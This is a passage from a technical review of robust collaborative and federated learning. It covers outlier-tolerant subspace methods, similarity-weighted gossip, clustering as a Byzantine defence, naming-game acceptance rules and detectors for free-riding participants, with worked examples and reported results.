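Huang and colleagues simulated 100 participants and raised the share of outliers from 0 to 80% in steps of five percentage points, with 100 repetitions at each level. They recorded the largest error among the honest participants. In the smaller of two settings, each participant had 100 records of 50 features, and the honest participants' coefficients lay in a five-dimensional subspace. The outliers' coefficients lay in five dimensions perpendicular to that subspace and were drawn from a range ten times as wide as the honest participants' range.

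RAS beat learning alone at every level of contamination, and its error rose only mildly as contamination increased. It did almost as well without the third step, so the shared directions were useful in themselves. A single regression on everyone's pooled data did worst at every level.

Five extra directions add little error. By a standard formula, fitting $k$ slopes to $n$ records with this simulation's noise gives a typical error of $\sqrt{k/(n-k-1)}$, which is 0.23 for five slopes, 0.34 for ten and 1.01 for all 50.

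At 80% contamination, RAS began to miss a few directions. In a rough calculation for the smaller setting, the average strength of an honest direction falls from 1.15 without contamination to 0.52 at 80%, while the threshold is 0.31. With only 20 honest participants, the weakest directions can fall below the threshold. At 90%, the average would be about 0.37, so RAS would probably miss honest directions regularly.

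In another simulation, half the participants were bad and the total number of participants rose from 25 to 190. The error of RAS first fell and then levelled off. More participants make the shared directions more accurate, but each participant still has only 100 records for fitting its own slopes.

#### Outliers in many directions

The hardest test for RAS had outliers spread over 65 dimensions. Each participant had 150 records of 80 features, and the honest subspace had five dimensions. RAS still beat learning alone, but its advantage shrank as contamination rose. The next table applies the same formula to this test, assuming that the kept directions contain the honest subspace exactly, so the errors are best-case estimates, not measured results.

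| Contamination | Most directions the server could keep | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 25 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 55 | 0.76 |
| 65% or more | 70 | 0.94 |
| Learning alone | 80 | 1.08 |

The tolerable share depends on the kind of outlier. A group can keep most of the benefit of collaboration when 80% of its participants are low-rank outliers, but it loses much of that benefit when 50% are scattered outliers.

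#### Outliers that are too small

Several methods clip long coefficient vectors before combining them. If the server expects a share $\varepsilon$ of outliers, it shortens the longest $\varepsilon T$ vectors to the length of the next longest. This works when the outliers' vectors are long, but Huang and colleagues also tested outliers with coefficients drawn from a range only a tenth as wide as the range for honest participants.

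Suppose 60 of 100 participants are such outliers. The server clips the 60 longest vectors, which include all 40 honest ones, to the length of an outlier's vector. In the smaller setting, honest vectors typically have a length of about 2.6, while the outliers' estimates have a length of about 1 and are mostly estimation error, so clipping removes more than half of the honest signal. In the simulation, the methods that clipped got worse quickly once more than half of the participants were outliers, even though these methods were given the true share of outliers.

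RAS without clipping was unaffected. It usually kept just the honest directions, because the outliers were too weak to reach the threshold.

Of these tests, this one is closest to a group with uninformative participants. A participant with random labels has a true coefficient vector of zero, so its estimate is entirely estimation error. If all 100 participants in the smaller setting were like this, the strongest direction would typically reach about 0.24, below the threshold of 0.31. Participants with random labels therefore dilute the group without adding dimensions, while those with unrelated but predictable data, like the seven that follow the tide, do add dimensions.

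### Methods that need a small share of outliers

Tian and colleagues proposed two methods, one of which is a spectral method that resembles RAS but clips the vectors and keeps exactly $r$ directions. If bad participants provide the strongest directions, the method keeps those and drops directions that the honest participants need.

The guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ to be below a small constant divided by $r$. When the server knows $\varepsilon$, the bound contains a term of order $\sqrt{r\varepsilon}$, which more records don't reduce. Ignoring constants, this term is 0.45 with $r=5$ and 4% contamination, while the error of learning alone falls from 0.74 with 100 records to 0.23 with 1,000. Participants with plenty of data would then have no guaranteed gain from taking part.

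The simulations by Huang and colleagues, who gave the spectral method the true $r$ and $\varepsilon$, show the same weakness. Without its final step, which works like the third step of RAS, the method did much worse than learning alone once contamination passed roughly 10%. Adding that step only brought it level with learning alone.

The other method by Tian and colleagues fits all the regressions together and penalises differences between the participants' subspaces. Its outlier term is about $\varepsilon r^{3/2}$ times the error of learning alone, so it shrinks with more records. For large groups, this guarantee can be better than the one for RAS. If 100 of 10,000 participants are bad and each points in its own direction, they can fill all 50 dimensions, and the bound for RAS then guarantees no gain. With $r=5$, the other method's outlier term is only 11% of the error of learning alone,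 if 1% is a small enough share for its proof to apply. In practice, RAS might still discard many of those directions as too weak.

Tian and colleagues tested contamination of up to 10%. At 2%, their two methods still did better on the honest tasks than learning each task alone, while every other method they tried did about as well as learning alone or worse. Tolerating even the small share their theory allows was therefore an advance.

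Newer methods built around one centre have similar limits. *Robust Multi-Task Learning for Principal Component Analysis* (Liu and Weng, 2026) studies participants with unlabelled data. Each participant computes the subspace in which its own data vary most, and the server looks for one central subspace close to most of these. A participant adopts the central subspace if it is close to its own, and otherwise moves only a limited distance towards it. The guarantees cover cases where at most 25% of participants are outliers.

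### What carries over to neural encoders?

Even for linear models, the theory requires each participant to have more records than features, by some constant factor, and a signal strong enough to be detected in its own regression. Participants with very little data, which need a shared encoder most, can't complete even the first step of RAS. Tian and colleagues note that their joint method can work with far fewer records, of order $r + \log T$, if participants give up the guarantee against negative transfer.

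The features also have to vary enough for each slope to be identifiable. If air temperature and road temperature almost always move together, a road's data can't show which of them affects traffic. Kim (2026), in *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds*, points out that earlier robust analyses, including the one by Tian and colleagues, exclude such data. RAS also assumes that the features vary enough. Kim measures disagreement between participants' predictions instead of their slopes, which preserves the fallback to learning alone without this assumption. But Kim's method assumes that most participants have similar coefficient vectors, not just a common subspace.

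A small test on real data shows what can happen outside the assumptions. Tian and colleagues used smartphone recordings from 30 volunteers to distinguish walking and standing from sitting and lying. Each volunteer had 561 features but only about 140 to 205 training records. Learning alone misclassified 1.66% of the test records. The spectral method misclassified 1.47% with ten shared dimensions but 1.85% with five, so its safeguard did not fully prevent negative transfer. The joint method beat learning alone in both cases, with errors of 1.25% and 1.33%. Nobody added outliers to these data, and Huang and colleagues tested RAS only in simulations.

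Some of the theory extends to nonlinear models. Tian and colleagues cover logistic regression and some others, and Cai and colleagues cover a similar class without outliers. In all of these models, the encoder is still a linear map, and only the step from its output to the prediction is nonlinear.

The decomposition is harder to apply to neural encoders. The seventh slope means the same thing for every road because it belongs to the same weather reading, but the seventh hidden unit in one network may have nothing to do with the seventh in another. In a vertical split, the inputs also differ, so a rain sensor and a traffic meter have no comparable coefficient vectors to put in one matrix. In joint training, participants' updates to a shared encoder can cancel each other, whereas squared terms cannot.

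The idea of leaving spare room in the embedding might carry over. If an embedding has more dimensions than the honest participants need, unrelated participants could use the extra ones, and each honest head could learn to ignore them. The linear results suggest that this would work for many unrelated participants if they share the same signal, but less well for a few dozen with different signals. One could test this by separately varying the embedding width and the number of distinct unrelated signals, while keeping the share of unrelated participants fixed.

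Osmotic Learning's alignment step shrinks any signal that only some participants have, so it doesn't use spare room in this way. Its groups are closer to a list of candidates. But the participants have no labels, so unlike an honest road in RAS, they can't check which candidate helps them predict anything.

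## Can agents learn whom to listen to?

Agents can learn whom to listen to if they have their own evidence to check messages against. In RAS, an honest road ignores the tide because the tide does not help predict its traffic. Other methods also decide separately for each agent whom it learns from, instead of applying one rule to everyone. Some do this by comparing model updates, which can mislead early in training and are fairly easy to imitate. A more promising approach is for each listener to test messages against its own observations, but the main experiments with this approach include no dishonest speaker.

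### Weighting peers by similarity

Gossip learning has no server. Participants send their models to their neighbours, and each merges the models it receives into its own. *Chisme* (Kuttivelil and Obraczka, 2025) gives more weight to models that seem to be changing in the same direction as the recipient's.

Participant $i$ keeps a copy of its model from before its last round of training, $\theta_i^{old}$. When a neighbour's model $\theta_k$ arrives, it computes two differences:

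$$\Delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_i^{old}, \qquad \Delta_k = \theta_k - \theta_i^{old}$$

It takes the cosine similarity of the two and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, which gives $S'$. The weight also depends on experience, roughly the number of records a model has trained on. Let $\alpha$ be the neighbour's share of all the experience that participant $i$ knows about. The published formulas then simplify to

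$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} = S'\,\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

where $\eta$ is the weight of the neighbour's model, so the merged model is $(1-\eta)\theta_i + \eta\,\theta_k$.

With ten equally experienced participants, $\alpha$ is 0.1. A neighbour whose model moves in the same direction as the recipient's gets a weight of 0.1, one that moves in the opposite direction gets 0, and one that moves in an unrelated (perpendicular) direction gets 0.053, slightly more than half the full weight. If eight such unrelated neighbours each send one model, they replace about 35% of the recipient's model, compared with 57% without the similarity factor.

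Neighbours also report their own experience. If one of the ten claims a thousand times as much experience as the others, its weight is 98% even when its model is unrelated. Chisme is designed for honest participants with different data, and the tests include no dishonest ones.

The test closest to this report's question used handwritten digits from MNIST. The researchers divided 100 participants into five groups and swapped a different pair of labels in each. To any one group, every other group mislabels up to four of the ten digits. A second test used FEMNIST, split by writer. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate Chisme was than three alternatives. In the poor network, participants had fewer connections and about half of the messages were lost.

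| Test | Over central averaging | Over clustering (FLIC) | Over plain gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, good network | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| FEMNIST, poor network | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Swapped labels, good network | 4.7 | −1.4 | 10.3 |
| Swapped labels, poor network | 5.0 | 0.9 | 8.4 |

Similarity weighting helped most where participants contradicted each other. Clustering did slightly better when the groups were clearly separate and the network was reliable, perhaps because it can cut off other groups completely. In a third test, on weather prediction at 25 Irish stations, Chisme reduced the error by only 2% to 7%.

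The researchers measured accuracy on each participant's own dataset right after local training. That training could have repaired a bad merge, so the scores may understate the harm.

### Splitting participants into clusters

*Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) starts with ordinary federated averaging and splits the participants only if no single model suits them all. For the two roads with opposite reactions to rain, the shared model settles at a slope of 0.5, where the gradients are −3 and 3. The average gradient is zero, so training has stopped making progress, but the model still fits neither road well. The server splits the participants when it detects this combination.

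The server then computes the cosine similarity between every pair of updates and splits the participants into two clusters, choosing the split that minimizes the highest similarity between updates from different clusters. Each cluster continues training separately, and the server repeats the check within each one.

Agents should wait until training has converged before comparing gradients. If the shared slope starts at −4, the two roads' gradients are −12 and −6. Both push the slope upwards, so their cosine similarity is 1 and the roads look like ideal partners. Early in training, similarity mostly shows that everyone has the same basic things to learn. Osmotic Learning had a related problem when it formed wrong groups partway through training.

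Waiting also protects honest participants with unusual data. If one model can suit both the hospital in the polluted area and the others, all their gradients approach zero and the server has no reason to split them.

In a simple case, the split does separate a participant with random labels. Suppose two roads have a true slope of 2 and a third has random traffic, so its best slope is zero. The shared model settles at a slope of 1.33, where the gradients are −1.33, −1.33 and 2.67. The split isolates the third road, and the other two can then reach the correct slope.

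The guarantee weakens when there are many kinds of data. With $k$ kinds and exact gradients, the proof allows a similarity of up to $\cos(\pi/(k-1))$ between participants on opposite sides of the split. This limit is −1 for two kinds, 0 for three and 0.95 for eleven. As in the linear theory, many participants with the same unrelated signal are easier to handle than a few that are all different. The worst case seems to be rare, though. In simulations with random gradients of 100 numbers each, the server almost always found a correct split, even with more than ten kinds of data.

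### Clustering as a defence

Sattler and colleagues already described adversaries as a special case of participants that no single model can suit. In 2020, Sattler, Müller, Wiegand and Samek developed the idea in *On the Byzantine Robustness of Clustered Federated Learning*. According to *Federated Learning*, an overview by Fraunhofer HHI, where much of this work took place, the method reliably detects Byzantine participants and removes them by putting them in separate clusters.

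Cosine similarity ignores length, so a participant can send an update that points in nearly the right direction but is a hundred times too long. The update stays in the honest cluster and dominates the average. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) proposes a successor, ClippedClustering, which automatically shortens long updates. The study compared eight robust schemes under five kinds of attack and concluded that all of them, including ClippedClustering, had limited robustness.

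Another option is to use a robust rule inside each cluster. *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment* (2019) proposed a version of this before the Byzantine paper by Sattler and co-authors. The server runs a clustering algorithm designed to tolerate Byzantine participants, then trains each cluster with a Byzantine-robust method. Robust rules work best when honest participants have similar data, as those in the same cluster should.

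### Accepting a message if it fits

Participants can also judge individual messages instead of whole partners. In the Metropolis-Hastings naming game, two agents look at the same object from different viewpoints and try to agree on a name for it. *Symbol Emergence as an Interpersonal Multimodal Categorization* (2019) introduced the idea. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022) generalised it to agents that learn from raw images in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*.

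Each agent turns its view of the object into an internal representation $z$. The speaker then proposes a name $w^*$, chosen at random but favouring names that suit its own view. The listener, which currently uses the name $w$, switches to the proposed one with probability

$$r = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(z_L \mid w^*)}{P(z_L \mid w)}\right)$$

Here $P(z_L \mid w)$ measures how well a name explains the listener's own view. After going through all the objects, the listener retrains on the names it now uses, and the agents swap roles. The speaker never learns whether the listener accepted a name, and neither agent receives a reward.

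Suppose the rain sensor and the traffic meter are naming the hour at 8 a.m. as "wet" or "dry". The traffic meter has recorded heavy traffic, which has probability 0.30 in a wet hour and 0.12 in a dry one. It currently uses "wet", and the rain sensor proposes "dry". The ratio is 0.12/0.30, so the traffic meter accepts with probability 0.4. If it were using "dry" and the rain sensor proposed "wet", the ratio would be 2.5 and it would always accept.

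If this continues for many rounds with the probabilities held fixed, the traffic meter uses "wet" for the following share of the time.

| How often the speaker proposes "wet" | With the acceptance rule | If the listener accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 80% |
| 50% (uninformative) | 71% | 50% |
| 20% | 38% | 20% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

On its own evidence, the traffic meter would give "wet" a probability of 71% (0.30 against 0.12). An uninformative speaker does no harm, because it leaves that probability unchanged. A good speaker raises it to 91%, the correct result of combining both agents' evidence. Taniguchi and colleagues prove that the game combines evidence correctly in general. The combined evidence for a name is proportional to $P(z_S \mid w)\,P(z_L \mid w)\,P(w)$, where $z_S$ is the speaker's view, $z_L$ is the listener's, and $P(w)$ is how common the name is. The speaker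 already proposes names in proportion to $P(z_S \mid w)\,P(w)$, so the acceptance step only has to supply the listener's factor, $P(z_L \mid w)$.

If the traffic meter is instead broken and uninformative, with readings equally likely in wet and dry hours, the ratio is always 1. The meter then accepts every name and so copies the rain sensor, which is the best it can do. But it may have learned chance patterns in its own noise, in which case it will reject good names. When the meter becomes the speaker, the rain sensor can still reject its proposals.

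The last row of the table shows the rule's main weakness. A speaker that always proposes "dry" eventually gets the listener to adopt it, because the listener changes names only in response to proposals. After five attempts, there is only an 8% chance that the traffic meter still uses "wet". The meter also retrains on the names it accepts, so later false proposals may fit better. The rule assumes that the speaker honestly reports its own evidence, and it counts a repeated false proposal as new evidence each time.

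### Does the acceptance rule help in practice?

Taniguchi and colleagues tested the rule on 10,000 handwritten digits, which one agent saw upright and the other saw rotated by 45 degrees. They also used photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetables, with a rotation of 25 degrees. In the next table, grouping measures how well each agent's names match the true categories, and agreement measures how often the two agents use the same name. For both measures, a perfect score is 1 and chance is about 0.

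| Rule | Digits: grouping (two agents) | Digits: agreement | Fruit: grouping (two agents) | Fruit: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rule | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Accept everything | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.58 |
| No communication | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64, 0.65 | −0.08 |
| One system that sees both views | 0.81 | n/a | 0.74 | n/a |

With the acceptance rule, the agents did about as well as a single system with access to both views. On the fruit images, agents that accepted everything did worse than agents that never communicated, even though both partners were honest and saw the right object. This is probably because each agent had to adopt the other's names while those names were still immature or wrong.

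*Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) extended the game from two agents to any number. People may judge a partner's names in a similar way. In *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023), people played a comparable game, and the rule predicted their acceptance of a partner's names better than four alternative models did.

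### Agents that see differently

The agents in those image tests had the same kind of network. By contrast, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, gave two agents different image encoders and kept the encoders fixed. The agents looked at slightly different crops of the same photograph and exchanged captions of five symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of 100 with no initial meaning. The listener generated its own caption, used the acceptance rule to choose between that and the speaker's caption, and then trained on the one chosen. Training used about 118,000 photographs and ran for 40 epochs.

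The researchers compared the acceptance rule with four controls, using two moderately different encoders. The table shows how similarly the agents' captions were organised (1 is perfect), how much the captions revealed about what the other agent saw, and how often an agent could use its partner's caption to pick the right photograph out of ten.

| When the listener accepts | Caption similarity | Visual information | Right photograph |
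|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rule | 0.87 | 0.286 | 62.0% |
| Using a classifier for matching captions | 0.72 | 0.099 | 38.3% |
| Always | 0.77 | 0.037 | 15.8% |
| At random, equally often as the rule | 0.01 | 0.009 | 10.0% |
| Never | 0.04 | 0.039 | 9.8% |

Agents that always accepted had similar captions, but they came close to collapse, using only 3.5 different captions on average, compared with about 91 under the acceptance rule. Random acceptance did no better than guessing, so the result depends on which messages the listener accepts, not how many.

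Random acceptance scored 47.8% in the reverse test, which involved picking the right caption for a photograph. Those captions contained almost no visual information, so the test in the table is probably the better measure.

The next table shows what happened as the encoders became less alike. Encoder similarity measures whether the two encoders treat the same pairs of photographs as similar. A shared caption is one that both agents gave to at least ten of the same test photographs.

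| Encoders | Encoder similarity | Caption similarity | Right photograph | Shared captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 0.94 | 75.5% | 78 |
| Moderately different | 0.42 | 0.87 | 62.0% | 47 |
| Very different | 0.07 | 0.67 | 35.5% | 11 |

Moderately different agents shared fewer captions, but each caption was about as specific as before. Very different agents shared only a few broad ones. Their language also worked better in one direction. In the reverse test, the first agent could use its partner's captions 70% of the time, while the partner could use the first agent's only 48% of the time. Even so, these agents did much better than the same pair without communication.

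The agents' acceptance decisions were close to arbitrary at first. The rule's derivation assumes that the captions an agent tends to produce for a photograph are also the ones it judges to fit. The correlation between how likely an agent was to produce a caption and how well it judged the caption to fit was −0.03 at the start and rose to about 0.77 by epoch 40. A useful language still developed, so early mistakes need not be permanent.

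The results come from three runs per condition. The researchers left out a fourth run because the agents that always accepted had collapsed to repeating a single symbol. The acceptance rule did slightly better in that run than on average, so leaving it out did not inflate the method's results. A more important limit is that both agents always saw the same photograph. A natural next test would give one of them random images.

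### Reward without shared meaning

Agents with a common task could judge their partners by whether cooperation succeeds. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that success can be misleading.

In their game, a sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal. A receiver in another room hears the signal and opens or closes a switch. Both then get the same reward, which is positive if the action suits the light. Neither agent sees what the other saw or did, and each plays both roles over time.

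Suppose the switch must be open for red and closed for green. Agent 1 sends "ba" for red and "ko" for green, and Agent 2 has learned to open the switch when it receives "ba". Agent 2 sends "ko" for red and "ba" for green, and Agent 1 has learned to open the switch when it receives "ko". They succeed every time, even though "ba" means red when Agent 1 sends it and green when Agent 2 does.

Across 1,000 repetitions with two agents, the average reward reached its maximum of 1.00 after 10,000 episodes. But the receiver responded to a signal as the sender would have in only 49% of episodes. Most repetitions ended with either fully shared or fully opposite meanings, in about equal numbers.

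When a third agent joined, the average reward was only 0.80, even after another 10,000 episodes. Groups of three that had interacted freely from the start reached 0.99, with matching meanings 98% of the time. When a fourth agent joined these groups, the reward dropped to 0.82 in the first 100 episodes but was back at 0.99 after 10,000.

Three agents are enough to force a single shared code. Let $s_i$ be the code agent $i$ uses to send and $r_i$ the code it uses to receive. Two agents communicate successfully only if $s_1 = r_2$ and $s_2 = r_1$, which allows a different code in each direction. With three agents that all interact, $s_1 = r_3$ and $s_2 = r_3$, so Agents 1 and 2 must send in the same code. The same reasoning applies to every other pair, so all three agents must send and receive in one code.

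Having three agents is not enough if two of them never interact. The agents again reached a reward of 0.99, but their meanings matched only half the time. When the researchers let those two interact, the reward fell, and after 10,000 episodes it had recovered only to 0.71. The learning method may partly explain this failure, since the agents had stopped exploring by then and had long been rewarded for their old habits.

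For collaborative learning, this means that a good result with one partner doesn't prove that the two participants represent the world in the same way. Checking every pair in a group of three is a stronger test, but it still wouldn't show that the group's shared representation is useful for any other task.

### Closed groups, unusual partners and imitators

Selective listening can also separate participants that should work together. In Chisme, a low weight lets two models drift further apart, which may lower their similarity and their weights again. Unrelated neighbours keep about half of their influence, which makes Chisme a weak defence but also prevents groups from separating completely.

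Clustering is stricter, and Sattler and colleagues warn that splitting up compatible participants usually makes their models worse because the groups stop learning from each other. Their server therefore keeps the model from before each split, so participants can return to it if the split turns out badly. A newcomer starts with the most general model and moves down the tree of splits towards the participants with the most similar updates. Keeping earlier models is a sensible safeguard against accidental splits, but it is less useful after an attack because the attackers helped to train those models.

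A similarity score would undervalue partners that are rare but useful. For a rain sensor, it would favour a second rain gauge over a traffic meter, although the traffic meter has more to add. The acceptance rule handles such partners better because it penalises contradiction rather than difference. If the rain sensor cannot tell an accident from roadworks, both names explain its reading equally well, and it accepts whichever one the traffic meter proposes. *Multiagent Multimodal Categorization for Symbol Emergence* (2021) supports this, since agents that lacked some senses still became better at sorting objects by exchanging names with a partner. However, the results with very different encoders suggest a limit, because those agents ended up sharing few names.

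Imitation is the hardest problem for methods based on similarity. In Chisme, a neighbour can send an agent's own model straight back to it. If the agent hasn't trained again in the meantime, $\Delta_k$ equals $\Delta_i$, a perfect match. If the neighbour also added a harmful change as large as the agent's last update and perpendicular to it, the cosine similarity would fall only to 0.71 and $S'$ to 0.85, so the harmful model would keep most of its weight.

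Attacks on clustering show how damaging this kind of weakness can be. *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning* (Vo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests two newer clustering schemes, FL+HC and PACFL. The attackers start by causing the server to group together participants whose data differ, then exploit the resulting conflict between each participant's best model and the cluster's average. They need no information about the honest participants or the defence.

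The attacks harmed up to 54% of participants and reduced accuracy by up to 48%. When attackers made up only 0.1% of participants, they still harmed about 4%, or roughly 40 victims per attacker. Attackers could still harm up to 38% of participants when either of two existing Byzantine defences was added to FL+HC.

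## What signs give away a participant that adds nothing or does harm?

No single sign is enough to identify these participants. A participant that sends noise tends to differ from the rest of the group, while participants that copy the shared model or coordinate an attack tend to agree with the others too closely. Honest participants with rare data also differ from the group, so a detector that looks only for outliers can remove the most useful participant and keep the attackers.

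### Low contribution scores

A contribution score estimates how much each participant adds to the shared model. FedAvg in effect scores participants by the number of records they report, but a free-rider can report any number. The server could instead test each participant's model on data of its own, but it often has no data that represents all participants. Many newer scores therefore use only the updates that participants already send.

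The server then has to decide how low a score must be to count as suspicious. Servers often use the z-score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Suppose five participants score 0.24, 0.23, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.10. The mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.051, so the last participant has a z-score of −1.96. With five participants, a z-score calculated this way can't go below −2, because an extreme score also inflates the standard deviation, so a server using the common cut-off of −3 would never flag anyone.

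A robust z-score replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. In the example these are 0.22 and 0.01, which gives the last participant a z-score of −12. But this version can exaggerate small differences when everyone contributes about the same. If the scores are 0.204, 0.201, 0.200, 0.199 and 0.196, the last participant gets a z-score of −4 for being only 0.004 below the median.

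### Updates that move in few directions

*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues, 2026) bases a score called SpectralFed on how varied a participant's update is. The score uses only the final layer of a classifier, which has one row of weights per class. A participant with data from many classes moves many rows in different directions, while one with a handful of records moves them in only a few directions.

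If $M$ is the update to this layer, the server computes the eigenvalues of $MM^\top$ and divides them by their sum. This gives the share $p_j$ of the update that lies in each of $C$ perpendicular directions, where $C$ is the number of classes. The score is the entropy of these shares:

$$S = -\sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j \log p_j$$

An update spread evenly over ten directions scores $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, and one spread over two scores 0.69.

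Ukaye and colleagues tested this in five runs on CIFAR-10, flagging participants by robust z-score. One of the five participants was a free-rider that had copied a few images many times to make its dataset look as large as the others. The method reliably flagged the free-rider in the middle and later parts of training. Early on, it missed the free-rider more often and sometimes flagged an honest participant. They suggest that the participants' scores had not yet separated, which is when a robust z-score is most likely to exaggerate small differences.

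A free-rider that knew about the score could beat it by sending random numbers, because noise spreads almost evenly over all directions. For a final layer with ten classes and 128 inputs, the noise would have an entropy of about 2.26, close to the maximum, so the free-rider would look like one of the best contributors.

The score also doesn't account for what the other participants have. A participant with two classes that nobody else holds gets the same low entropy as one with two common classes. SpectralFed was validated against the accuracy each participant reaches when it trains alone, and the correlation was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 when participants held the same number of images but different numbers of classes. But a clinic that sees only rare diseases would also rate poorly on that measure.

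### A free-rider next to a Maverick

A Maverick is an honest participant whose data includes classes that are rare or missing elsewhere. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CELM, a score designed to tell Mavericks from free-riders.

The server checks what each participant's model has learned about each class. It starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the model's raw score for a class such as "truck". The score should climb high if the participant trained on many trucks and stay low if it trained on hardly any. The server subtracts a baseline, measured in the same way on the shared model, and sets negative results to zero. The result, $q_{i,c}$, is the evidence that participant $i$'s model has learned class $c$.

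A participant's contribution is its average share of the evidence over all $K$ classes:

$$\hat c_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{q_{i,c}}{\sum_{j} q_{j,c}}$$

Each class counts equally, so a participant that provides all the evidence for a rare class gets full credit for it. The last column in the example below compares the participant's three evidence values, treated as its update, with the group's average update.

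| Participant | Evidence for classes A, B, C | CELM score | Cosine similarity to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three ordinary participants | 10, 10, 0 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Free-rider with a few common records | 2, 2, 0 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Maverick with the rare class C | 0, 0, 10 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The free-rider's update is short but points in the usual direction, so it gets the same cosine similarity score as the ordinary participants' updates. A check based on that score would flag the Maverick instead.

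Ukaye and colleagues tested this on two image datasets with five participants, first with a free-rider among ordinary participants and then with a free-rider and a Maverick in the same group. They compared CELM with three other scores. CFFL tests each model on validation data, CGSV uses cosine similarity to the average update, and ShapFed makes a similar comparison for each class.

The first number in each cell is the chance that a randomly chosen honest participant scores higher than the free-rider. This is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. The second number is the share of honest participants that the method wrongly flagged, averaged over a range of z-score cut-offs.

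| Dataset and group | CFFL | CGSV | ShapFed | CELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, free-rider only | 0.52, 38% | 1.00, 0% | 1.00, 1% | 1.00, 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, free-rider and Maverick | 0.67, 29% | 0.79, 24% | 0.97, 23% | 1.00, 8% |
| CIFAR-10, free-rider only | 0.76, 31% | 0.96, 8% | 1.00, 1% | 1.00, 3% |
| CIFAR-10, free-rider and Maverick | 0.67, 32% | 0.08, 15% | 0.97, 7% | 1.00, 11% |

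Without a Maverick, similarity to the average worked almost perfectly, so a test with only ordinary participants and free-riders would have made CGSV look like a good detector. With one Maverick added, CGSV scored 0.79 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.08 on CIFAR-10. A method that ranks only the Maverick below the free-rider would score 0.75, because the other three honest participants would still rank above the free-rider. The Fashion-MNIST score is close to that. The CIFAR-10 score is much worse and means that the free-rider usually ranked above almost every honest participant. The paper doesn't explain why the two datasets differ so much.

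CELM always ranked the free-rider last or nearly last. But on CIFAR-10 it wrongly flagged 11% of honest participants in the group with a Maverick, more than ShapFed did. Even with a perfect ranking, the server has to choose a cut-off, and the 11% is an average over cut-offs, many of which were evidently too strict for CELM's scores. The server also doesn't know whether the group includes a free-rider, and if everyone is honest, an honest participant will still rank last.

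Undervaluing a Maverick also harms the shared model. A separate test without a free-rider used each score to weight participants during training. With CGSV, accuracy on the rare classes was zero on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it was 40.0% with equal weights and 61.2% with CELM. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 81.8% with equal weights and 90.8% with CELM.

CELM measures whether a participant has learned something, but not whether what it learned is true. A participant that labelled random noise as the rare class might well teach its model to give that class a high score, and so would look like a Maverick. A tide gauge in the road network would pose the same problem, because its data are easy to learn and no other participant has them. Ukaye and colleagues assume there are no deliberate attackers, and note that overconfident models can distort the evidence.

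The method also computes scores only during the first 5% of rounds (ten of 200 in the CIFAR-10 runs) and then freezes them, because participants soon learn about every class from the shared model. A participant could train honestly for those ten rounds, stop, and keep its weight for the remaining 190.

### Free-riders that start honestly

*Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) studied participants that train for two rounds and then stop. An organisation might do this if its budget or priorities change. A detector that adds up evidence over time can miss the switch because the honest rounds keep counting in the participant's favour.

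The easiest disguise is to resend the latest change in the shared model, which looks like a typical contribution because it is the average of everyone's work. To make faking harder, the server also collects a record of each participant's training, a table that counts how often each weight in the second-to-last layer moved more than the layer's average. Honest training produces a range of counts, but a participant that invents only a final model has no steps to count, and in the simplest fake every entry is zero or the maximum. Nakamura also designed a better disguise, which spreads the copied change over imaginary training steps and adds a little noise to each.

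The detector, S2-WEF, computes two scores in every round without using earlier ones. The deviation score measures how much a participant's counts differ from everyone else's. The mimicry score measures how closely the participant's counts match those expected from a copying free-rider. The server can calculate the expected counts because it has the same old models that the free-rider copies.

The table shows the percentage of free-riding each score detected on its own. "Noisy copy" means the received model with random noise added, and "camouflaged copy" is Nakamura's new disguise. Adult is a dataset of income records.

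| Dataset | Disguise | Deviation score | Mimicry score | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Noisy copy | 100 | 0 | 88 |
| Adult | Camouflaged copy | 0 | 99.6 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy copy | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Camouflaged copy | 86 | 100 | 100 |

The noisy copies stood out from the group on both datasets. The camouflaged copies blended in completely on Adult, but most of them stood out on CIFAR-10. On Adult, one score caught the first disguise almost every time but was useless against the second, and the other score did the reverse.

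The full method sorts participants into two clusters based on both scores. It flags the more unusual cluster only if at least half of its members exceed the cut-off for one of the scores. Nakamura tested it in 40 settings, each with one free-rider among ten participants. The average F1, which combines the share of free-riding caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was at least 0.90 in 39 of the settings. It was 0.86 in the other, mostly because an honest participant's counts happened to resemble the simulated copy in one run.

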